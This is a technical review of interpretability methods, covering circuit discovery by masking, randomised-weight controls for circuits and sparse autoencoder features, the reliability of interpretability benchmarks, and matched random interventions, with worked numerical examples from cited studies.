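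Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two nodes if the output of one is part of the input to the other. Because every module adds to the residual stream, most pairs of nodes are connected, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and tests each edge in turn:

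1. Replace the signal along the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. Remove the edge permanently if the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold.

One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, and earlier researchers had found all of them by hand.

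Other methods train a mask, which gives each edge an adjustable number that controls whether its signal passes. Gradient descent tunes these numbers together, favouring good outputs and few edges. At the end, every edge is either on or off, and the network's weights are unchanged.

To score the result, Mueller and colleagues compare logit differences:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

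where the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. If the full model's logit difference is 3.3, the empty circuit's is 0.1 and the candidate's is 2.5, the candidate's faithfulness is 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75. On their benchmark, mask training was among the best methods for locating circuits.

The result of such a search on a random network depends on the target. ACDC's target is the full model's predictions. An untrained language model gives every word nearly the same probability whatever the prompt, so ACDC would probably remove every edge and the empty circuit would count as faithful. A mask optimised for correct answers can instead give the network an ability it lacks. If the logit difference is 0.01 for a random network, 0 for the empty circuit and 2 for the masked network, the faithfulness is 200. Mueller and colleagues use one summary measure that increases with faithfulness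 and another that penalises any distance from 1, so only the second would penalise this result.

### How a mask can build a solution

Suppose five edges carry the same signal x to a unit, with random weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.7, −1.1 and 0.3. Together they deliver 0.4x, but a mask can change that without altering any weight:

- Keeping 0.7 and 0.3 delivers 1.0x.
- Keeping 0.9 and −0.4 delivers 0.5x.
- Keeping −1.1 and 0.3 delivers −0.8x.

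Five edges have 32 subsets and twenty have over a million, so a wide random layer contains a subset of edges that closely matches almost any moderate weight the task requires.

Some subsets of randomly weighted networks perform well on real tasks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a search that found a subset of a large random-weight image classifier that matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-34, a smaller classifier trained in the ordinary way. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) did the same for translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* Their masked transformer, with learned embeddings and one layer of random weights, reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another.

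The information about photographs and languages came from the examples used to train the masks and, for the translation result, also from the embeddings. Finding a mask that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the underlying network had learned that task.

As a control, *Break It Down* (2023) repeats its mask training on randomly initialised models. Similar results there would mean that the subnetworks' behaviour didn't depend on what the original models had learned. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) compares masks with a small MLP probe. On random models, the masks were much less accurate than the probe at parsing sentences and recognising names. The parameters the masks kept were spread evenly across the layers, whereas in the trained model they clustered in different layers for different tasks. Masks can evidently be constrained enough to pass this control,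 but each method has to be tested.

### Masks on trained language models

The same freedom can mislead researchers about a trained model. In weight-sparse language models, training keeps most weights at zero so that the circuits will be small and readable. Masking such models produced readable circuits, but it also produced one for a nonsense task. In sentences that should continue with "he" or "she", the mask had to make the model predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a similar result on the real task. The model does represent gender, and the mask could use that representation, but the link from gender to "is" and "when" did not exist before masking.

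The mask also changed what components did. One attention head normally attends to the name, but in the masked model it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. Anyone who studied this circuit alone would miss how the original model finds the name.

Another test used sentences like "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". The training sentences always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required loss, and many of those produced circuits that used this shortcut. When both people had the same gender, these circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

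Normalisation enlarges whatever an ablation leaves behind, so small circuits can look better than they should. When the experimenter held the normalisation divisors at their values from the full model, circuits became much larger. Holding the divisors fixed improved results on the same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in another, so it is only a partial remedy.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits for the same task. After finding one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, they trained another mask with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

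| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with only this circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with everything except this circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's ordinary operation, whereas in self-repair a backup takes over after an ablation. They also found a circuit of only three edges, and still found good circuits when they excluded any one of those edges.

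The accuracies in the table suggest that circuit B may not normally run alongside circuit A. Deleting A leaves 1,193 of B's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to about chance for a choice between two names. Unless B depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with A, it seems to work only when the mask has switched off the rest of the network. The mask would then have created the mechanism by removing interference.

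The search has enough options to do this, since there are roughly 2 to the power of 7,200 ways to choose 1,158 edges from the 32,500 or so available. However, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and the actual overlap is twice that despite the penalty, so some edges may be more likely to be selected because of the model itself. Running the same pair of searches on a GPT-2 with random weights would help to show how much the masks can achieve without trained weights.

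### Counting explanations in small networks

In very small networks, researchers can check every circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They ran every possible subset of this network as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

Logic gates could be assigned to the units in each circuit in 535.8 consistent ways on average, or 45,543 in total across the circuits. One reason is that the researcher has to choose a threshold for reading a unit's activation as 0 or 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit computes OR, and with a threshold of 1.5, it computes AND. Both descriptions fit the unit equally well, so the choice depends on how the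 researcher interprets the units that follow.

Méloux and colleagues also started from candidate algorithms and searched for where a network could implement them. For two formulas, they found 159 ways to match the intermediate steps to units, each with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. In another XOR network, they tried 56 formulas and found perfect matches for four.

The criterion therefore did reject 52 formulas. The totals also exaggerate the disagreement, because some explanations differ mainly in their labels. One of the four successful formulas puts "p or q" in the same unit where another puts "neither p nor q", which is the same information with 0 and 1 exchanged. But either of two units in the first layer could hold that value, so the evidence doesn't settle where the network computes it.

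The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Units per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median matches, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No trained network had exactly one explanation when the analysis started from circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations and matches, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

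Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in random networks, but they only looked at random networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This differs from the usual randomised-weight control because these networks could do the task, so a perfect circuit in one of them is not a false positive. The result shows that a network can have many explanations without being trained, so comparing a trained network with random ones won't reveal which explanation is right.

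### Two sufficient pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest example of this problem. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is

Y = A OR B

so Y always equals X. A candidate circuit keeps some of the internal nodes and sets the others to 0. If it keeps only A, then Y = A OR 0 = X, which is correct. Keeping only B works equally well, and so does keeping both. Keeping neither gives 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. Three circuits therefore have perfect faithfulness.

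In this example, preferring smaller circuits rules out the circuit with both nodes, which is the only one that describes the whole network. It also leaves A and B tied, because swapping them doesn't change the network, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must rate them equally.

Interventions on single nodes resolve the ambiguity. Each circuit predicts what will happen when a researcher sets A or B to a fixed value, and a circuit that leaves out a node predicts that changing it will do nothing. If X is 0 half the time, the circuits make these errors:

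| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | A set to 0 | B set to 1 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Setting A to 1, for example, makes the real output 1 for every input. The circuit with only B still predicts X, so it is wrong whenever X is 0. Setting A to 0 makes the circuit with only A fail, because it predicts an output of 0 although B still carries the input. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the output correctly in every case.

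Adding interventions can shrink the set of circuits that fit perfectly but never enlarge it. The tests were easy to choose here because there are only two nodes and their roles are known. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

### Tests against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned common expectations about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

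- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the rest of the network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied these to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, and the other four from trained transformers.

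| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that scored 3.29 on every prompt where the model scored 3.30 would fail, because the model would score higher every time. Passing either this test or the independence test means only that the data showed no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss one. The failures of minimality are easier to interpret. Removing about half the edges from the later-year circuit, or about 20% from the indirect object identification circuit, hardly changed how well the circuit matched the model.

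A more flexible test compares the published circuit with 100 random circuits from the same trained model. To pass at the settings used, the published circuit has to match the model better than at least 96 of them do. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges.

A large random circuit can easily miss something essential, so that comparison is less decisive than it sounds. If each edge is included independently with 90% probability, a random circuit has less than a one in a thousand chance of containing all of a given set of 68 edges. The random circuits also involve no search, so a mask trained on the nonsense pronoun task would probably outperform them on that task too. Repeating the search on networks with random weights would be a fairer comparison for a circuit found by search.

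Shi and colleagues also removed each of the four circuits found in trained transformers, which did more damage than removing the same number of edges from elsewhere in the network. However, when they used activations from a corrupted prompt as replacements, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero-ablation, so the damage from removing a circuit is not by itself a reliable measure of the circuit's quality.

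### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit can also depend on which prompts a researcher used. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs. Both methods average their estimates over many prompts and build a circuit from the highest-scoring edges.

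In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repetition allowed, and repeated the circuit search on each. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.561 across three language models and three tasks. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have about this overlap.

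Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In exact measurements of edge effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds a good deal of noise.

The circuit found also depends on the search settings. On the later-year task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one version of EAP-IG gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. Only three of the smaller circuit's ten edges were also in the larger one, although each circuit differed from the full model on about 20% of prompts. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, and the most it could have been for circuits of these sizes was 0.36.

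The results for indirect object identification in the same Llama model deserve less weight, because the circuits were poor and poor circuits can be expected to differ from one another. These circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

Instability is a separate problem from having several correct explanations. More prompts or better estimates may stabilise a noisy search, but they give no reason to choose A over B in the two-pathway network. A search that always broke the tie in favour of A would be perfectly stable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over 100 or more resampled datasets before calling a circuit stable. That would be a useful minimum, but meeting it wouldn't show that the circuit was learned, because a result forced by the architecture is also stable.

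### Random networks that can compute

Randomised-weight controls assume that a random network lacks the mechanism in question. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, show that this isn't always safe. They froze the random blocks of two-layer transformers and trained only the embeddings and the final matrix that turns states into logits. These are the median accuracies on new examples from ten runs, by the number of dimensions in the residual state:

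| Task | Random blocks, 1,024 | Random blocks, 16 | Fully trained, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The embeddings can't solve the tasks alone because they encode each token and each position separately, so the random blocks must compute anything that depends on a combination of tokens. On the marker task, the attention patterns even resembled those of induction heads, which a researcher would normally take as a sign of learning. Training only the final matrix did not produce near-perfect accuracy on any of the tasks, so the choice of inputs to the random blocks was crucial.

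An alignment map or a mask might use the same resources. A high score on a random network could therefore mean that the search built a solution, or that it found a computation the random weights already made possible. Either way, the score is poor evidence of learning in a trained network. But in the second case the method may be working correctly, so the score isn't proof of a fault.

Zhong and Andreas also trained two-layer transformers with 128 dimensions to memorise arbitrary associations between numbers. Fully trained models memorised 80.5% of the associations, while models in which only the embeddings and the final matrix were trained memorised 4.5%. Random networks are therefore a safer null for claims about stored facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, than for claims about simple algorithms, such as finding a repeated name.

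## Sparse-autoencoder features against random baselines

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split a layer's activations into smaller parts, called features, which researchers label and edit one at a time. An SAE can produce convincing features from a model with random weights, so convincing features alone are not evidence that the model learned them in training. A good score on a trained model is also not enough to show that the SAE has learned the model's features, because an SAE that is itself partly random can score well.

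### How researchers train an SAE and edit its features

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations z, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Column j of W_dec is the direction of feature j, written d_j. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty on the size of z that keeps most features at zero. Some versions, such as TopK, instead keep only the k largest activations. To edit feature j, a researcher replaces its activation z_j with a new value and adds the change in activation, times d_j, to the model's state. For example, if d_j is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is 2, ablating the feature subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from the state, while raising its activation to 10 adds (4.8, 6.4).

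| Control | Model | SAE | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the model | Random weights | Fully trained | The features reflect what the model has learned |
| Freeze part of the SAE | Trained | Partly random | Training the SAE found the right features |

An SAE can pass either control and fail the other. A good SAE might describe a random model's activations accurately, and a poor one might score well on a trained model because that model's activations are already organised by meaning.

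### Interpretable features in random models

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with redrawn weights or the original starting weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features based on text that activated them. In a test called fuzzing, the language model then received new examples with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature.

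In Pythia-6.9b, the fuzzing scores for trained and randomised models overlapped. Scores were near chance only in the control that gives each token fresh noise as its embedding. In reconstruction quality, too, the randomised models were generally closer to the trained one than to the noise control. The interpretability scores distinguished trained from randomised models at the smallest sizes, where the randomised versions scored relatively low.

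Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference when they measured how many different tokens activate a feature. They took the feature's total activation on each token and computed the entropy of that distribution. A feature that responds only to "nature" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

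The noise control, in which no token has a stable vector, also had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone does not indicate abstract features.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs work on random transformers. One is that random weights preserve sparse structure already in the input. If x = Dz, where z is sparse and the columns of D are feature directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

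Wx = (WD)z

Random layers may preserve sparse structure already present in their inputs, so that the same few features are active but have new directions. Random layers may also create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs could describe the output about as sparsely for unstructured Gaussian inputs as for inputs built from sparse features. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

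### Anthropic's comparison with shuffled weights

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had already run an SAE on a random model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They made the model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the data does.

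In an appendix to Bricken and colleagues' earlier study, Claude predicted feature activations from descriptions, and the random model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to single-token features, which are very easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, while the random model's scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. Heap and colleagues, however, describe the study as one where automated scores separated trained from random models.

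The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, because models with different kinds of features can have the same average score. Suppose single-token features score 0.95, contextual features 0.80 and incoherent ones 0.55. A random model with 70% single-token and 30% incoherent features would average 0.83, as would a trained model with 20% single-token and 80% contextual features. The average would then be useless as a test for learning, even though the two models' features differ greatly.

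One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that several interpretability researchers considered Heap and colleagues' result valid but thought the automated scoring partly explained it.

Bricken and colleagues also had evidence that doesn't depend on when a feature is active. Their SAE was trained only on the MLP's activations, not on the weights that turn those activations into logits. If a feature responds to Arabic text and also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the data alone can't explain the match. Claude used each feature's description to predict which tokens the feature would promote, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The median score was 74% for the trained model's features and 50% for the random model's.

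Human ratings also favoured the trained model, but the scoring gave it an advantage. Up to 3 of the 14 points were for sensible effects on the logits, which a model with shuffled weights can't have. The direct test of the logits is better evidence, though it is easier to run in a one-layer model, where no later layers come between a feature and the output.

Another way to distinguish a trained model from a random one is to train several SAEs on each with different seeds and check whether the same features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also get high interpretability scores, but that their features do not recur across seeds.

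### Recovering features when the answer is known

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the SAE itself. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 features and the correct sparsity. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average, and compared each true direction with the most similar direction in the SAE.

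When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered, so the other designs had a real fault that could not be seen from the variance they explained.

In a more realistic version, some features occurred about once in 16 samples and others about once in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations, so an SAE can rebuild much of the signal while missing nearly all of the rare features.

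The features in these simulations are independent, unlike those in real text. Partly random TopK SAEs also remained competitive with trained ones on real activations, so the simulations don't show that TopK solves the problem for language models.

### Partly random SAEs on a trained model

For their tests on language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

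- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay random, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that trigger the features stay random, but the SAE learns the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each feature direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

Their headline comparison puts the restricted SAEs close to the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single restricted version achieves all of these scores. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

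| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result is the easiest to explain. From a dictionary of 73,728 features, the test picks the one that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features in a dictionary this large will match a concept by chance. When the probe could use five features instead of one, the trained SAE's lead over the best restricted SAE grew from 0.03 to 0.05.

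Some restricted SAEs also had features with abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people, whereas single-token features dominate in random models. A trained model probably places texts with similar meanings near one another, so even a random direction with a high threshold can pick out a meaningful group. In that case the meaning comes from the model, so the feature's description is weak evidence that the SAE learned anything in training.

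Only the soft-frozen SAE matches the trained one on editing, and it is much less random than its name suggests. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f any direction at right angles to it. The constraint allows

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true feature will almost never lie within reach of any starting direction. That rules out close matches, but it leaves room for a large learned part in every feature. Several features can also share the work. If five of them each contain the same f, their sum has a similarity of about 0.86 with it.

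Tightening the constraint lowered the editing score from 0.73 at a minimum similarity of 0.8 to 0.71 at 0.9 and 0.68 at 0.95. The score was 0.56 when the directions were drawn in the same way but kept fixed. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the score falls as the constraint tightens. The drop from 0.68 to 0.56 is just as informative, because it suggests that even a small learned change in direction helps considerably.

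### How the editing score works

The editing test, called RAVEL, measures whether a researcher can change one fact about a subject without changing others. To make the model place Paris in Japan, the procedure encodes both "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies some of Tokyo's feature activations into Paris's, and decodes the result back into the model. A mask, trained on examples, determines which features to copy. The score is

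(cause + isolation) / 2

where cause measures how often the target fact changes as intended, and isolation how often other facts stay the same, such as the language people speak in Paris. If the country changes in 60% of tests and other facts survive in 84%, the score is 0.72.

Random directions can do well here partly because the mask, like the circuit masks in the previous section, can select a combination that has the right effect, even if no single feature represents "country". The SAE provides 32 features for every dimension of the model's state. The unfrozen half of the SAE has also adapted to the random half during training.

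The scale of the score also makes weak results look better. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, and an edit that replaces every fact about Paris with the corresponding fact about Tokyo scores 1 and 0, so both average 0.5. The trained SAE in the table scores 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05. The frozen decoder's raw score is about three-quarters of the trained SAE's, but its margin above 0.5 is only about a quarter as large.

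In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, all the SAEs scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing, including the fully trained ones. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The small gaps between trained and random SAEs in these layers are better evidence that the editing test was not working than that random SAEs edit as well as trained ones.

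Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests also give stronger evidence for the benefit of training than their headline suggests. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at single-feature probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. With three seeds per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't establish that trained SAEs and baselines performed equally. The researchers present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs, and recommend reporting the gap on each measure.

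### Measuring abstractness

Heap and colleagues called for measures of how abstract a feature is, and later work has proposed some. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that supposedly represent reasoning and measured how much of each feature's activation fell on the 30 tokens that activate it most strongly. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30% to 78% of the features had more than half their activation on those tokens. Features tied to a few tokens are therefore common in trained models too.

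*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) measures how widely a feature draws on the preceding text. It computes how strongly the feature's activation responds to a small change in each token's embedding, squares these values, and scales them to sum to 1. The feature's nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, which is higher when the feature depends on more tokens.

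Contextual features had higher nonlocality than token-level features in 73–84% of pairs. Features with high nonlocality were also less likely to respond when the researchers inserted misleading tokens (a correlation of −0.46). However, they were somewhat more likely to miss paraphrases (0.27), which an abstract feature should recognise. Nonlocality needs its own randomised-weight control, because attention with random weights also mixes information from many tokens.

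Lin and colleagues used the measure to examine features that help a model resist jailbreaks. Most of the effective features had low nonlocality and responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent. Such a feature can help control the model even though its apparent meaning is wrong.

### Stricter benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the measures in the widely used SAEBench collection. On two of them, which measure how removing features affects probes, an SAE's score could get worse during training. Taken literally, these scores would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

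Chanin also rescored a fixed SAE with different random seeds to find how large a difference between two single runs must be to be reliable. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one feature and 0.016 for automated interpretability. The headline gap of 0.03 between trained and partly random SAEs could therefore be noise for probing but not for interpretability, although the two papers' interpretability tests may differ. A newer probing benchmark with 113 datasets instead of 5 lowers the threshold to 0.004, so it would be better for repeating the comparison. Even with this benchmark, variants of the same SAE design were hard to tell apart.

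Better similarity measurements would not be enough if an SAE feature can have the right direction and still do nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested for this on artificial data with known features. It counted a known feature as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, and then ablated and steered the matching SAE feature. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of the recovered features were inert because the matching SAE feature never activated when the true one was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, up to 77% were inert. Korznikov and colleagues' recovery rates are also based only on comparing directions, so they may overstate how many features an SAE can detect.

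Counting features with causal effects distinguishes trained from random parts of an SAE, but a higher count doesn't mean a better SAE. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the features whose estimated effect on the output passed a fixed threshold. A trained SAE had 328. Replacing its decoder with random directions lowered the count to 225. Replacing only its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040, because the random encoder activated nearly every feature and the trained decoder gave each one a meaningful direction.

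## Matched random interventions on the trained network

To test whether an effect depends on the particular direction, component or donor (the run that supplies a patch's activations) they chose, researchers keep the trained weights and randomise the intervention. Randomising the weights tests only whether the effect depends on training. An effect could vanish under random weights and still appear when almost anything in the trained network is changed, in which case it would not show that the chosen direction has a special role.

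| What the researcher randomises | What stays equal | What an equal effect would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of an added vector | Its length | Any push of this size will do |
| The SAE features to ablate | Their number, and how often and how strongly they activate | Removing any comparable features will do |
| The attention heads to patch or ablate | Their number and the token positions | The choice of heads doesn't matter |
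| The donor | The heads, positions and kind of task | The donor's specific content doesn't matter |

A simpler check replaces an activation with itself, which should not change the output at all. If the output changes, the code may be writing to the wrong layer or token. The check misses mistakes that affect reading and writing equally, such as always using the token before the intended one for both. A useful second check is a patch with a known result. For example, copying the whole final state from the clean run must give a score of 1.

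### Subtracting the random effect

In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), models could either answer a multiple-choice question or give up points to consult an expert. All seven models in the main experiment often consulted the expert even when the deduction was so large that a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer of their own. To study how the stated deduction affects this choice, the researchers patched the residual stream of three models between prompts that asked the same question on different terms. They measured the decision margin, the log-probability of consulting minus that of the most likely answer.

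As a control, they applied a random perturbation of equal norm (length) and subtracted its effect:

control-adjusted effect = (patched − unmodified) − (random − unmodified)

For example, if the margin is −0.5 without an intervention, 0.7 after the patch and −0.2 after the random perturbation, the patch's effect is 1.2, the random effect is 0.3 and the control-adjusted effect is 0.9. The unmodified margin would cancel out of the control-adjusted effect if it were the same for both interventions, but You and colleagues measured it again in the same batch as each intervention, which should remove small numerical differences between batches.

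They made 36 comparisons across models, token positions, changes of terms and prompt settings, each with patches in both directions. In 18 of them, both patches shifted the margin significantly in the predicted direction.

The random perturbation doesn't control for effects that the architecture guarantees. For example, a patch that copies the final token's state late in the network also transfers the donor's answer. The researchers limited this problem by patching that token at a layer no more than 90% of the way through the model.

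### Random features

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and technical tasks while they steered it towards an unrelated topic. The model occasionally wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again. It restarted and gave a better answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. None of the tested models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

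To find features involved in self-correction, one study compared SAE activations on answers paired with the right question and on answers paired with the wrong one. Ablating the 26 features it found lowered the rate of successful self-correction to 2.8%. The study also ablated three sets of 26 random features instead, matched to the originals in how often and how strongly they activate. With these ablated, the rate rose to 4.2%, which was not a significant change.

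The tested ablation lowered the rate by 1.0 percentage points and the random one raised it by 0.4, so the control-adjusted effect is −1.4 points. The raw drop of 1.0 is safer to quote, because the 0.4 rise may be noise and subtracting it attributes it to the tested features. With only three random sets, a rank-based test can't give a p-value below 1/4.

The match may also be less close than it looks. McKenzie and colleagues matched the features on unsteered text, but the tested features were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages before a self-correction as in responses without one. In those passages, the tested ablation may therefore have removed a larger vector than the random one did. Matching on steered text would fix this.

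The control supports the claim that these features matter more than random ones, but it doesn't show what they do. About half of them were more active on mismatched answers, as a detector of off-topic text should be. The rest were about equally active on both or more active on matched answers. On 20 new prompts, ablating either group lowered the rate by a similar amount, which the researchers had not expected.

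### Random heads and donors

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how models learn a simple rule from examples in the prompt. Each example has three unrelated words, and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). Earlier work had found three groups of attention heads that carry out this task. Wessel copied their outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. The control patched the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. These are the accuracies for Gemma 2-2B, a small language model:

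| Examples in the prompt | Rule | No patch | Circuit heads | Random heads | Control-adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ABA | 1.0% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 55.5 points |
| 0 | ABB | 7.5% | 72.5% | 8.5% | 64.0 points |
| 1 | ABA | 16.5% | 87.5% | 9.0% | 78.5 points |
| 1 | ABB | 57.0% | 93.0% | 47.0% | 46.0 points |

The circuit heads clearly matter, but the adjusted gain needs the raw figures beside it. In the last row, patching the circuit heads raised accuracy by 36 points. The other 10 points of the 46-point adjusted gain come from the random patch lowering accuracy.

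The random heads were also a weak baseline, because Wessel drew them from heads that had not shown a significant effect in the earlier analysis. Drawing from all the heads would give a fairer estimate of what a random choice can achieve.

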